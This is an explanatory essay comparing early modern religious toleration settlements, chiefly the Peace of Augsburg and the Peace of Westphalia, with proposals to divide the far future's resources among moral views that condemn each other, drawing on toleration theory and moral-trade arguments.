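# Religious toleration settlements as precedents for dividing the future among views that condemn each other

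## What do religious settlements and a divided future have in common?

Religious toleration settlements are the treaties, edicts and legal arrangements with which early modern rulers ended or contained conflict between communities that rejected each other's religion. The best known are the Peace of Augsburg (1555), the Edict of Nantes (1598) and the Peace of Westphalia (1648). The Ottoman Empire had separate arrangements for governing its Christian and Jewish subjects. These settlements divided territories, churches or offices without requiring the parties to agree about God, and people continued to live beside neighbours whose worship they thought wicked.

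Some writers on the very long-term future propose a similar division. They expect that people, or their successors, may one day control the resources of many galaxies and will still disagree about what a good world looks like. The holders of rival moral views could then split those resources, with each group running the share of resources or territory that the settlement assigns to its view.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a simple way to divide the future. They doubt that people will converge on one moral view, even with superintelligent advisers to help them reflect, and think bargains between views are a likelier route to a very good future. In their example, most people hold ordinary moral opinions, while a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing.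 The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians fill all the other galaxies within reach as their theory recommends. Each group gets a future very close to the best one possible by its own standards.

Each group gives up little in this bargain because the two want different things from resources. One galaxy is enough for nearly everything that people with common-sense moral views want, whereas utilitarian value keeps growing with resources and does not depend on where they are. Forethought lists other differences that leave room for deals: some groups might want rocky planets to live on, some might care specially about our own solar system, and some might be more willing to wait. Philosophers call an exchange moral trade when both parties think it has made the world morally better.

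The example also depends on each group being indifferent to what happens in the other's galaxies. Suppose instead that the majority found the utilitarian galaxies appalling because they held trillions of minds engineered only for pleasure. The majority would still own the Milky Way, but the more galaxies the utilitarians received, the worse the majority would consider the deal. Its modest needs at home would no longer make it easy to satisfy.

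### Condemnation and rivalry

A condemning view here means a moral or religious view that counts some of what others do in their own domain as wrong or bad, even when that conduct does not affect the view's holders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a broader attitude in *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay on how to treat agents whose values differ from one's own. He pictures the world as regions, each properly under the control of some person or group, with private property as the plainest case. Some preferences concern the borders, such as wanting nobody to steal or trespass, while what he calls "meddling preferences" concern what other people do inside their own regions.

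Carlsmith's test case is a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and store them in boxes in their garages. A liberal has no complaint against them, but someone who wants every resource to do as much good as possible does, because the money could have bought something better. Carlsmith argues that many moral theories lead to the same complaint, because an axiology (a theory that ranks whole worlds as better or worse) evaluates all regions together and has no natural place for boundaries between them. A theory could in principle rank worlds only by how well people respect each other's borders, but he rarely finds one that does. If he is right, meddling preferences may well be common among the parties to any division of the future, since people with strong opinions about distant galaxies are likely to hold such theories.

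Meddling comes in degrees. A neighbour who wishes Jim would swap trashy television for Mozart thinks Jim's evenings could be better, while one who thinks Jim spends his evenings in idolatry condemns them.

Condemning a view is different from competing with it for resources, as another of Forethought's examples shows. Annie and Bob both think worship enormously important, but they worship different deities. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob each probably have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other, even though they both value worship, because no single activity counts as worshipping both deities. (People who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom, by contrast, can build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.) In Moorhouse and MacAskill's telling, Annie's only trouble with Bob is that his temple uses stone that could have gone into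 hers. She need not think his worship bad, and she need not mind if somebody gave him a galaxy that she could never have used.

If Annie believes idolatry is wrong, giving Bob resources that he will use for idolatry makes the world worse in her eyes, even if she loses nothing. Whether she objects to such a gift is a fair test for distinguishing competition over resources from condemnation of how others use them. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants had both kinds of quarrel. They competed for church buildings, land and revenue, and they also thought each other's worship an offence to God. Dividing the property deals with the competition, but each side still finds the worship across the border offensive to God.

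Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, had already suggested that factions divide the future among themselves before anyone launches the first self-replicating space probes, and his main example involves condemnation. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including predation and pain. Animal welfarists want to end the pain, even if that means eliminating most habitats. If they fight, each side has an even chance of winning total control, which it values at 100, and it values defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. Tomasik's compromise removes many of the animals that the ecologists care least about, keeps some of everything for diversity's sake, and adds robots and simulations that do not suffer. He guesses that each side might value this at about 60. The gain comes from changing what happens inside the ecosystems, whereas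 a border with untouched nature on one side would have left the welfarists with much of what they object to.

Extending his arithmetic with invented figures shows when a border would be enough. If one side values its own total victory at 100 and the enemy's at −60, because it condemns what the enemy would do, an even fight is worth 20 to that side. The two sides could instead split the territory in half.

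- If both the good and the bad grow in proportion to territory, the split is worth 50 − 30 = 20. That equals the value of the fight, and only the cost of war speaks for peace.
- If half the territory already satisfies the side almost completely, as the Milky Way satisfied the common-sense majority, the split is worth about 100 − 30 = 70.
- If the practice does nearly all its harm by existing anywhere at all, the split is worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the side would rather gamble on the fight.

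So it matters a good deal whether people who condemn something care how much of it there is or want it gone altogether. Those who want it gone altogether are poor candidates for a territorial settlement unless they would lose a great deal by going to war.

Condemnation also gives each side new ways to hurt the other. A majority that makes the rules can ban what a minority values, and Forethought lists this as one way the most valuable futures could become unreachable. And someone who condemns a practice is easy to extort. If Bob cares about animal cruelty and Alice does not, she can demand resources from him by threatening to be cruel to animals, and having her own share of the future would make the threat easier to carry out.

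### What toleration means

Toleration means deliberately not suppressing a practice that one judges wrong and could try to suppress. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* entry, the political philosopher Rainer Forst divides the concept into three components. The objection component is the judgement that the practice is wrong or bad; without it there is only indifference or approval. The acceptance component is a set of reasons for putting up with the practice, which outweigh the objection without cancelling it. The rejection component sets the limit of toleration, which is reached when the reasons against the practice become stronger than the reasons for putting up with it.

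By this definition, the two groups in the Milky Way example have nothing to tolerate, because neither objects to the other. The liberal who is indifferent to the paperclips isn't tolerating them either. Forst adds that toleration must be voluntary, so a person who endures what he is powerless to stop is not tolerating it. On his account, a weak minority can still be tolerant if its members would refrain from suppressing others even if they had the power to do so. Outsiders can't easily check whether a group meets this condition, which becomes a practical worry whenever a weak party that has kept the peace grows strong.

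Forst distinguishes four conceptions of toleration, which can exist side by side in one society.

- **Permission:** an authority or majority lets a minority live by its beliefs on condition that the minority accepts a subordinate position, as in the Edict of Nantes.
- **Coexistence:** groups of roughly equal power leave each other alone because each prefers that to conflict, as in the Peace of Augsburg.
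- **Respect:** people who think each other badly wrong about how to live still recognise each other as moral and political equals, under common rules that all can accept.
- **Esteem:** people see something of real ethical value in a way of life that they nonetheless find mistaken in part or less attractive than their own.

In *Between Domination and Justice*, Forst writes that under the permission conception the authority controls all three components: what is objectionable, why to allow it and where to stop. Coexistence is more equal, but it is a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that a stronger party may see no further reason for tolerance once the balance of power shifts. Carlsmith makes a similar point about boundaries. In the picture of the future he takes from the AI-risk writer Eliezer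 Yudkowsky, only hard power and ethics can make them bind. A coexistence settlement relies on power, and respect would supply the ethics.

Early modern religious settlements may offer evidence about how to divide the future among views that condemn each other, because their parties sincerely condemned each other and still had to divide things. The analogy treats a confession as a condemning view, a prince's territory as a share of the future, and the emperor and his courts as whoever will enforce the division. Each of these matches could fail, so the analogy has to be tested. Most people today would say that a Mass or a Lutheran sermon injured nobody, but some practices inside a future share might have victims. Forethought also expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, an option sixteenth-century princes did not have.

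### Why each confession condemned the others

The Reformation began in 1517, when Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, published his theses against the church's sale of indulgences, which promised relief from punishment for sin. Within a few decades western Christians had split into confessions, branches of Christianity with fixed statements of belief. The three that matter for the German settlements are the Catholic, the Lutheran, and the Reformed or Calvinist, whose leading theologian was John Calvin of Geneva.

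Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists disagreed about how God saves people. According to the comparative table in the University of Oregon's *Sixteenth-Century Theologies*, Catholics held that people have free will and can earn some merit, so salvation depends on both faith and good works. Lutherans denied free will and merit, and held that salvation depends on faith alone. Calvinists believed in double predestination, the doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved and who will be damned.

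In the Catholic Mass, the priest offers Christ's body and blood to God as a sacrifice for the sins of the living and the dead. In 1537 Luther set down in *The Smalcald Articles* what his side could and could not yield at a planned church council, and he would yield nothing on the Mass. The section *Of the Mass*, in the Book of Concord, calls it "the greatest and most horrible abomination". He argued that only Christ's death takes away sins, so a ceremony in which people try to earn forgiveness by their own work denies the central article of the faith. Luther recalled that Campeggio, the pope's envoy, had said at Augsburg that he would be torn to pieces before he gave up the Mass. Luther replied that he would be burned to ashes before he accepted it, and concluded that the two sides were "eternally separated and opposed to one another".

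The Catholic reply came from the Council of Trent, the assembly that restated Catholic doctrine against the Protestants. According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *The Council of Trent*, the bishops reaffirmed the Mass as a real sacrifice in the council's last period, in 1562 and 1563. Their canons, in Hanover College's *On the Sacrifice of the Mass*, made it an offence to condemn the Mass. They pronounced anathema, or excommunication, on anyone who called it a bare commemoration or who said, more or less as Luther had, that it blasphemed Christ's sacrifice on the cross.

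Reformed Christians were no gentler. Their Heidelberg Catechism, a book of questions and answers for teaching the faith, calls the Mass "an accursed idolatry" (CCEL's *Question 80*), on the ground that worshippers adore Christ in the form of bread. The same answer places Christ's human nature in heaven and no longer on earth, which strict Lutherans also disputed. The synod of the Christian Reformed Church did not decide until 2004 that this language could not remain part of its confession in its existing form, as CRC Publications' *Catholic Mass No Longer Condemned as Idolatry* records. Its members had been living peacefully among Catholics long before that, so a church can evidently keep a condemnation in its official doctrine without anyone going to war over it.

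The stakes felt more immediate in the sixteenth century. The historian Benjamin Kaplan, whose *Divided by Faith* Peter Steinfels reviews in *Benjamin J. Kaplan* (History News Network), describes each town and village as a small copy of the whole body of Christianity. People believed that God's favour brought the community good harvests and that his anger could bring flood or famine, so tolerating a heretic next door seemed to risk both their food and their souls. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1781 that a neighbour's belief in twenty gods "neither picks my pocket nor breaks my leg", but most Europeans a century earlier would have found that view unthinkable.

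Kaplan's evidence complicates the analogy. Early modern believers partly feared for themselves, and distance eased that fear, since a God who punished whole towns for heresy might spare theirs if the heretics lived elsewhere. But they also condemned heresy in the strict sense, meaning wherever it occurred. Protestants believed the Mass offended God and misled souls no matter where a priest said it. People who object on moral grounds to events in a remote galaxy would have only this second kind of objection. Without fear for themselves, they would have one less motive for war, but a border would also do less to ease their concerns.

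Preachers had another reason to keep the quarrel alive. According to Kaplan, as First Things' *Via Negativa* reports, they defined their own churches by contrast with the others, so softening towards a rival blurred their own church's identity.

### The Empire that had to contain them

The treaties of 1555 and 1648 were settlements within the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of territories covering Germany, Austria, Bohemia and some neighbouring lands. Religious disputes there turned into disputes about territory and votes because of the Empire's constitution.

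The Holy Roman Empire was headed by an emperor, whom seven prince-electors chose under a decree of 1356. Three were archbishops and four were lay rulers. The office carried few powers of its own, as the University of Oregon's *The Institutional Structure of the Holy Roman Empire* explains, and an emperor's strength depended mainly on the lands he held as a prince. From 1438 the office went almost without a break to the Habsburgs, the ruling house of Austria, who stayed Catholic. An emperor could legally strip a disloyal prince of his lands but rarely did.

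The emperor faced the imperial estates, the princes, prelates and cities with a seat in the Diet, the Empire's assembly. They governed their own territories day to day. The Diet deliberated in three councils, one each for the electors, the other princes and the cities, though the cities had no vote until 1648. A majority within a council bound all its members, although they preferred consensus, and a decision became law when the emperor ratified it. Some votes belonged to church offices. Bishops and abbots who ruled territories had their own bench in the Council of Princes, and the archbishops of Mainz, Cologne and Trier were electors, so a prelate who turned Protestant could in principle take land and a vote with him.

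The Empire had two supreme courts above its territories. The Imperial Chamber Court, founded in 1495, drew its authority mainly from the Diet and judged breaches of the public peace, meaning any violent or coercive act by one member of the Empire against another. The emperor set up the Imperial Aulic Council in 1498 to compete with it, appointed its members himself, and used it for feudal cases and criminal charges against princes. Subjects of the smaller territories could appeal to either court, but most of the powerful princes held exemptions that prevented their subjects from appealing. Decisions of the two courts could be appealed only to the Diet.

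Lawyers argued for generations over who was sovereign in the Holy Roman Empire. Some said the emperor and others the estates, and according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Holy Roman Empire*, they eventually settled half-heartedly on calling the Empire a mixture. In practice, this left no neutral party with authority over the religious dispute. When the Diet met at Augsburg in 1555, the princes, bishops and cities who negotiated the terms owned the disputed territories, and a Habsburg presided.

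## What did the Peace of Augsburg divide, and why did it break down?

Ferdinand, a Habsburg, presided at Augsburg. He was king of the Romans, the title of the emperor's elected successor. His elder brother, Emperor Charles V, had spent much of his reign trying to avoid the kind of agreement Ferdinand was about to make.

### Why the estates settled

Charles had come close to restoring a single church by force. In April 1547 he defeated the Schmalkaldic League, the military alliance of the Protestant estates, at Mühlberg in Saxony. A year later he issued the Interim, an order setting out how Protestants were to worship until a church council ruled on doctrine. It let them keep married priests and give lay people wine at communion, but it brought back much Catholic ceremony. Most Protestants hated it, and the Catholic estates refused to be bound by it. In 1552 Maurice of Saxony, a Lutheran who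 had fought for Charles in 1547, led a revolt of princes that drove him out of Innsbruck.

The Catholic princes mostly stayed neutral. Schorn-Schütte (2011), in *Freiheit und Toleranz*, stresses that princes of both religions opposed Charles because they feared what they called "Spanish servitude". A Catholic prince who helped him defeat the Lutherans would have strengthened a ruler who could later turn on Catholic princes too.

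Ferdinand negotiated a truce with the rebels at Passau that summer. Bader (2016) notes that Charles and his councillors had concluded they could no longer defeat Protestantism. According to Kohnle's *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555*, Charles still refused to take responsibility for a religious peace, while Ferdinand embraced one to prevent more conflict.

The estates gave their reasons in the opening paragraphs of the Diet's resolution, which David Luebke translated for the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*. They found the quarrel over doctrine too large to settle in the time they had, and they recalled that thirty years of earlier peace agreements had left everyone as mistrustful as before. They therefore decided to make a lasting peace first and seek agreement on doctrine later.

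Some of those involved thought that any such peace would be a sin, so no border would have satisfied them. *Reichstag und Religion* (Wolgast 2010) uses the Diet's records to describe the extremes. Envoys of Ottheinrich, the Lutheran duke of Palatinate-Neuburg, wanted subjects to be free to choose Lutheranism but no other religion, because they said a Christian ruler could not allow "public idolatry". Konrad Braun, a jurist who served the bishop of Augsburg, argued that Catholics must never guarantee apostates the freedom to keep and spread a damned doctrine.

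They lost to a middle group around Ferdinand, the Lutheran elector of Saxony and the Catholic elector of Mainz, who put preventing war first. When the Protestants pleaded conscience in the final talks, Ferdinand replied that he had a conscience too. He said that he and the emperor had made many unwelcome concessions, and that the Protestants could now make a small one.

### What the estates agreed

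*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, an English translation from German History in Documents and Images, contains the main bargain in §15 and §16 of the resolution. In §15 the emperor, Ferdinand and the estates promised not to attack any estate for holding the Augsburg Confession, the 1530 statement of Lutheran belief, and not to force it to abandon its worship. In §16 the Lutheran estates promised the Catholics the same. Both promises covered land, revenue and powers of government as well as worship.

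The Peace of Augsburg was a set of promises between rulers. Each prince's share was his own territory, where he could set the religion under the right of reformation (*ius reformandi*). A Catholic duke had to tolerate Lutheran worship in Saxony, but in his own duchy he could suppress it as before.

People usually summarise this as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose the rule, his the religion", but the phrase is not in the treaty. Joachim Stephani, a law professor at Greifswald, coined it decades later. Brady dates it to 1586 in *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, but to 1612 in his notes to a translation of a later edict. According to an older history on the University of Mannheim's website, Protestant princes thought the principle confirmed their right to set up their own churches, while Catholics thought it confirmed their claim to suppress heresy at home.

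Under §17, the peace excluded everyone else, including Calvinists and the radical Protestants called Anabaptists, who baptised only believing adults.

The estates could not agree on what should happen to the land and vote of a prince-bishop who became a Lutheran. Ferdinand admitted this in §18 and imposed his own rule on the emperor's authority. This rule, the ecclesiastical reservation, required a prelate who left the Catholic faith to give up his office, lands and income at once, though he kept his honour. The cathedral chapter, the clergy who elected the bishop, would then choose a Catholic to replace him. Wolgast reports that the Lutheran estates drafted a formal protest but never lodged it. According to Brady, they never formally recognised the rule.

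Monasteries and other church property inside Lutheran territories were easier to settle, at least for past seizures. Under §19, Lutheran rulers could keep what they had taken by the time of the Treaty of Passau in 1552, unless it had belonged to an imperial estate. Ferdinand told the Imperial Chamber Court to refuse any lawsuit over this property. This made 1552 a baseline date, meaning that the settlement protected things as they stood then. But the estates wrote no clear rule for monasteries that rulers took later. Lutherans could point to §15, which covered church arrangements that "may hereafter be established". Catholics replied that a baseline date made no sense unless later seizures were illegal.

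Catholic bishops also had legal authority over faith, clergy and worship throughout their dioceses, many of which extended into Lutheran lands. In §20 the estates suspended this authority over Lutherans until the churches reunited, but let the bishops keep their rents and tithes. Because the estates did not abolish the authority, Catholics never had to admit that the bishops had lost it.

Under §23, no ruler could win over another ruler's subjects or protect them against their lord. This was probably the hardest ban to accept for anyone who condemned the neighbouring religion. A Lutheran prince who saw a Catholic neighbour forcing Lutherans to attend Mass could not intervene. English translators disagree about whether §23 forbade persuading foreign subjects or only forcing them. Catholics evidently thought it forbade both, since they were still complaining in 1629 that Protestants enticed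 and persuaded their subjects to leave the church.

Under §24, subjects who rejected their ruler's religion had the right to emigrate (*ius emigrandi*) with their families and to sell their property, once they had paid their back taxes and a reasonable fee for release from servile obligations. Lords kept their customary rights over serfs, so serfs could leave only if their lords agreed, according to German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*. Schorn-Schütte sees the right to emigrate as the first basic right for individuals in German law, but she also gives the opposite argument, that the estates let dissenters go to make each territory religiously uniform. Afterwards, Protestants stressed the subject's right to leave, while Catholics stressed the ruler's right to expel him.

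In imperial cities that already had both religions, §27 barred either group of citizens from abolishing the other's worship or taking its property. Schorn-Schütte observes that in practice this tended to favour the Catholics, because monasteries and bishops' seats survived in these cities and gave the Catholic revival a base.

In §25, the parties described the whole arrangement as temporary, to last only until Christians reunited. But they agreed that the peace would remain in force even if every council and conference failed to reunite them, and they called it "permanent, unlimited, and eternal". So Catholics could sign without conceding that the Lutheran church was there to stay, and Lutherans did not have to fear that their protection would expire.

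Much of the treaty's vagueness was deliberate. Wolgast explains that the negotiators left certain passages unclear so that each side could be content for the moment, expecting to control the interpretation when the time was right. The estates might not have reached any agreement without this ambiguity. But it left the hardest disputes to whoever would interpret the treaty, and religious disagreement was already dividing the courts and the Diet.

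### Ferdinand's separate declaration

On 24 September 1555, the day before the Diet approved the peace, Ferdinand signed another document to compensate the Lutherans for the ecclesiastical reservation. Many knights, towns and villages under the rule of prince-bishops had been Lutheran for years, and the right of reformation would have allowed the bishops to convert or expel them.

In the *Declaratio Ferdinandea* (German text in Europäische Religionsfrieden Digital, 2013), Ferdinand recounts that the Lutheran estates had asked for the treaty itself to protect Lutheran knights, towns and communities, and that the Catholic estates had objected. The two sides could not agree, so he decided the question on Charles's authority. Those that had long practised their religion in public could keep it until the final religious settlement.

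Ferdinand's declaration protecting Protestant subjects was open to legal challenge because a clause in the treaty voided any declaration contrary to it. Ferdinand wrote that the clergy had agreed, as a favour to him, not to apply this clause to his declaration. But he recorded their consent only in the declaration itself, which was not part of the Diet's resolution, so anyone who doubted the document could also doubt the consent. Catholics later refused to recognise the declaration, and Brady notes that they considered it a gross violation of the right of reformation. Protestants, for their part, did not accept the rule Ferdinand had made to protect Catholic land.

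### From Cologne to the Catholic League

The first big test of the reservation came at Cologne. In December 1582 Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg, the archbishop and elector, announced that he had left the Catholic church. He married soon afterwards and refused to resign. The electors of Saxony, Brandenburg and the Palatinate were already Protestant, so a Protestant Cologne would have given their side a majority of the seven votes in the next imperial election.

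The pope deposed Gebhard, and the cathedral chapter elected Ernst of Bavaria in his place. Enforcing the reservation took the Cologne War of 1583 to 1588, which Bavarian and Spanish troops won for Ernst. Most Lutheran princes, including the elector of Saxony, did not help Gebhard, partly because his keenest supporters were Calvinists.

The rule failed more quietly in northern Germany. Ferdinand had written it for a bishop who converted while his chapter remained Catholic. At Magdeburg, Bremen and other sees, the chapters became Protestant too and elected members of Protestant princely families to run the lands as "administrators". The Catholic estates refused to recognise these men or let them vote in the Diet.

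Meanwhile Calvinism had spread among princes whom §17 should have excluded. Frederick III, the Elector Palatine, adopted the Reformed faith in the early 1560s and commissioned the Heidelberg Catechism. At the Diet of 1566 Emperor Maximilian II tried to have the estates declare him outside the peace. Frederick insisted that he held the Augsburg Confession, which he could do because its main author, Philip Melanchthon, had reworded the article on communion in 1540 and the treaty did not specify which version counted. The Lutheran princes disliked his theology but would not expel a fellow elector. The ruler of Hesse-Kassel adopted Calvinism in 1605 and the elector of Brandenburg in 1613. These princes could never be sure that the law protected them, and the Palatinate became the leading advocate of armed Protestant alliances.

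The quarrel over bishoprics then damaged the courts. A committee of estates regularly inspected the Imperial Chamber Court and reviewed its disputed judgments. In 1588 it was Magdeburg's turn to serve, but Catholics would not sit with its Protestant administrator, so Emperor Rudolf II called off the inspection. Another committee took over the reviews, but the Palatinate and its allies walked out in 1601 because the committee was about to consider four judgments that ordered Protestant authorities to restore monasteries they had taken over after 1552. With nobody to review its disputed judgments, the Chamber Court could no longer settle the cases that mattered most, and Catholics increasingly sued in the emperor's Aulic Council instead.

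Donauwörth, a small imperial city on the Danube, showed Protestants what this could lead to. Most of its people were Lutheran, but it had a Catholic minority and a Benedictine abbey whose rights §27 covered. The Lutheran council held that, by custom, the monks could walk in procession only with their banners furled. The monks claimed the right to display them, and in April 1606 a crowd attacked their procession.

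The Aulic Council took up the case, and in 1607 Rudolf placed Donauwörth under the imperial ban, which stripped it of legal protection. Enforcing the ban would normally have fallen to the Lutheran duke of Württemberg, a leader of the city's regional association of estates, the Swabian Circle, but Rudolf gave the task to Maximilian, the Catholic duke of Bavaria. Maximilian's troops occupied the city that December. He kept it as security for his expenses and began making it Catholic. The original complaint had some merit, since the crowd had attacked people whom the treaty protected. But the emperor had appointed the judges, and a Catholic neighbour had gained a city by enforcing their verdict.

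A few weeks later the Diet met at Regensburg. The Protestants wanted it to reaffirm the Peace of Augsburg, but the Catholics would agree only if the estates also ordered the return of church property that Protestants had taken since the peace. The Palatine envoys walked out, others followed, and the Diet of 1608 broke up without passing a resolution. In May several Protestant princes formed a military alliance, the Protestant Union, under the Elector Palatine. Maximilian of Bavaria and a group of Catholic prelates formed the Catholic League the next year. The Diet of 1613 also failed, and no other met until 1640.

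### The war and the Edict of Restitution

The Thirty Years' War began with a dispute that the Augsburg treaty did not cover. In 1609 Rudolf had granted religious rights to the Protestant estates of Bohemia in a separate charter, the Letter of Majesty. In 1618 Bohemian Protestants, angry about the closing of two churches, threw the king's governors out of a window in Prague and rebelled. They offered the crown to Elector Frederick V of the Palatinate, the head of the Protestant Union, and he accepted. Emperor Ferdinand II and the Catholic League defeated him in 1620 and carried the war into Germany, where they won most of the campaigns over the next eight years.

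Ferdinand II used these victories to impose the Catholic interpretation of 1555. His Edict of Restitution of 6 March 1629 required Protestants to return more than a dozen prince-bishoprics and about 500 monasteries and other foundations that they had taken since 1552 (*The Catholic Triumph*, German History in Documents and Images). He sent commissioners to recover them and threatened anyone who resisted with the imperial ban. He also told the Chamber Court how to decide such cases in future and confirmed that the Peace did not protect Calvinists.

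The emperor presented all this as enforcement of an existing law with a plain meaning. He wrote that he had ordered a search of the imperial archives, which showed that the estates of both religions had willingly approved the ecclesiastical reservation. That is hard to believe, because his own grandfather, Ferdinand I, had written in the reservation itself that the estates could not agree. His better argument was that the estates had sworn to uphold the whole treaty, and a party that accepts a treaty normally accepts the parts it dislikes. He also rejected the declaration for Lutherans under prince-bishops, arguing that the Protestants would hardly have needed to ask for a separate document if the treaty had given subjects religious freedom.

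Even a correct interpretation of the treaty would have caused trouble when the emperor imposed it without the Diet, where Protestants could at least have argued and bargained. Many princes saw in this the beginnings of the strong monarchy that their grandfathers had resisted in 1552. Sweden invaded in 1630. In 1635, after years of further fighting, Ferdinand agreed to suspend the edict for forty years.

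### Was the treaty badly designed?

The historian Axel Gotthard argues that the estates tried to build a permanent legal and political peace by leaving aside the question of which religion was true. They managed this, with difficulty, until about 1580, but were less and less able to do so in the decades that followed, and the peace failed (Steiger 2006, *Axel Gotthard*, a review of Gotthard's study). Gotthard's account fits the later sixteenth century well, when men who had grown up inside fully separate churches replaced the generation that had negotiated at Augsburg.

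Peter Wilson, a historian of the Empire, rejects the idea that the peace was bound to end in a general war. In *The causes of the Thirty Years War 1618-48*, Wilson (2008) denies that irreconcilable religious antagonism caused the war. He argues that tension within the Empire coincided with a political and dynastic crisis in the Habsburg monarchy, and that people lost confidence that the emperor could resolve long-standing constitutional problems. In a later lecture, Wilson (2018) traces the Prague revolt to specifically Bohemian causes and blames the wider war on the failure to contain it. On the book site Rorotoko, he also credits the Empire with 63 years of internal peace between 1555 and 1618, a record that Germany did not match until 2008.

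That figure is right only for general war, because people in the Rhineland lived through five years of the Cologne War. Still, the Cologne War is good evidence for Wilson. It was fought over the clause that the parties had most openly failed to agree on, and control of the next imperial election was at stake, yet most princes stayed out. If the gaps in the treaty had made a general war inevitable, it should have started in 1583.

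Later escalations also depended on choices that people could have made differently. Rudolf could have let the duke of Württemberg deal with Donauwörth. The Catholic estates could have reaffirmed the peace in 1608 without adding a demand for property. Frederick V could have refused the Bohemian crown, as several of his advisers urged, and Ferdinand II could have taken his claims about church land to the Diet.

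The treaty's design still explains much of the breakdown. Princes fought over bishoprics, monasteries taken after 1552, the status of Calvinists, and the mixed cities. In each case, the estates had either left the rule vague or excluded or overruled one of the parties. Brady identifies the ecclesiastical reservation and the mixed cities as the exceptions that remained unsettled.

More seriously, the treaty gave the two sides no means of settling disputes over its meaning that both would accept when the stakes were high. Catholics had a majority in the Diet. The Chamber Court relied on the two confessions to cooperate in reviewing its judgments, and the Aulic Council depended on the emperor, who was Catholic. While emperors were cautious and princes remembered the last war, the vague clauses did little harm. Wilson is probably right that the Thirty Years War was avoidable, but avoiding it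 took continual restraint from people who thought their opponents were breaking the law as well as offending God. When negotiators revived the peace in 1648, they kept most of its principles but changed how the Diet handled religious disputes.

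## What did the Peace of Westphalia change, and did it work?

The Thirty Years' War ended in Germany with two treaties, both signed on 24 October 1648. Emperor Ferdinand III made peace with Sweden in the Treaty of Osnabrück and with France in the Treaty of Münster. The two treaties are known as the Peace of Westphalia, after the region where both cities lie. According to the Library of Congress, the war had killed nearly 20 percent of Germany's people.

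The religious terms are in the Osnabrück treaty, mostly in Article V. The negotiators opened that article by blaming the war mainly on grievances between the confessions, a claim Peter Wilson would consider too strong. The change they made was rather modest. They kept the Peace of Augsburg in force and made their own treaty the "permanent explanation" of its disputed articles, in the translation published by German History in Documents and Images. This meant that both sides had to stop using their own readings of the old text in court, though neither had to admit to having misread it.

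### A date instead of a ruler's choice

Under the Peace of Augsburg, a territory's ruler determined its religion. The negotiators at Osnabrück tied it to a fixed date instead. Article V §2 restored church affairs to their state on 1 January 1624, and later paragraphs applied this baseline to nearly everything the confessions had fought over.

The baseline year, 1624, was a compromise. Protestants had asked for 1618, before the emperor began winning, and Catholics for 1627 or 1630, by which time they had won back a great deal. Because 1624 came before the Edict of Restitution, Protestants no longer had to give up the church lands the edict had demanded. Catholics kept much of what they had gained in the first years of the war. Both sides could accept the distribution of churches in January 1624 without believing it was just, and witnesses could still remember it.

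Whoever held a bishopric or monastery on that day kept it until the churches reunited, or for ever if they never did. Under §26, this rule covered Catholic monasteries inside Lutheran territories. Where Catholics and Lutherans had shared a hospital or religious house, they were to go on living there in the same proportions as before. The old argument about monasteries seized after 1552 lapsed.

Under §31, the Lutheran subjects of a Catholic ruler could keep whatever public or private religious services they had held at any time in 1624. Catholics under Lutheran rulers had the same protection. Ferdinand I's declaration of 1555 had made a similar promise to Lutherans under prince-bishops, but this time the promise was in the treaty itself.

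A date is much easier to apply than a principle, because judges who disagree about God can still agree on whether a village had a Lutheran pastor in 1624, if records were kept. A date is also arbitrary, since a congregation that lost its pastor in February 1624 could demand him back, but neighbours who had lost theirs the previous autumn could not.

Dissenters who could not claim a right to worship based on practice in 1624 had weaker protections. Under §34 their rulers were to tolerate them patiently and allow them liberty of conscience. They could pray at home, attend services of their own confession nearby, and have their children taught by private tutors or at schools abroad. Under §35 nobody could shut them out of guilds, inheritances, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion. Early modern towns could make life impossible for a heretic without formal persecution, and §35 prohibited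 many of the ways they did so.

But the ruler could still make these people leave. Schmidt, in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*, notes that rulers could expel such subjects at three years' notice, and §36 explicitly lets a subject whose lord orders him out sell his property or have relatives manage it. The introduction in German History in Documents and Images therefore goes too far when it describes §34 as cancelling the ruler's right to make subjects choose between conforming and emigrating.

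Steiger, in *Concrete Peace and General Order*, says that the estates kept the right of reformation within the limits of the 1624 baseline. Schmidt writes that the baseline annulled the right, but Steiger's reading fits §36 better. Rulers had lost most of their power over established congregations, but individual dissenters were still exposed to it.

### One village under both treaties

A hypothetical example shows how these clauses work together. In 1624, a village has a Catholic priest and a Catholic count. In 1660, a new count inherits the territory and becomes Lutheran.

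Under the Peace of Augsburg, he could have dismissed the priest, installed a Lutheran pastor, and told the villagers to conform or sell up and go. Under the Treaty of Osnabrück, he can hear Lutheran sermons in his own castle, but the village keeps its Mass, its priest and the income that supports him. If the count installs a pastor anyway, the villagers can sue, and the judges need only establish what happened in 1624. (Had he been a prince-bishop, his conversion would have cost him the territory too.)

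Lawyers disagreed about whether he could leave the Mass alone and add a Lutheran service, perhaps in the same church at a different hour. Catholic rulers tended to claim the equivalent right in Protestant parishes, arguing that they took nothing away from anyone, and Protestants tended to deny that they had it. Sharing a church in this way became one of the most common causes of trouble after 1648.

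Suppose a weaver in the village becomes a Calvinist in 1670. He can pray at home and walk to a Reformed service in the next territory on Sundays. His guild has to keep him, and when he dies the village has to bury him. But the count may give him three years to leave. If he becomes an Anabaptist instead, the treaty gives him no protection.

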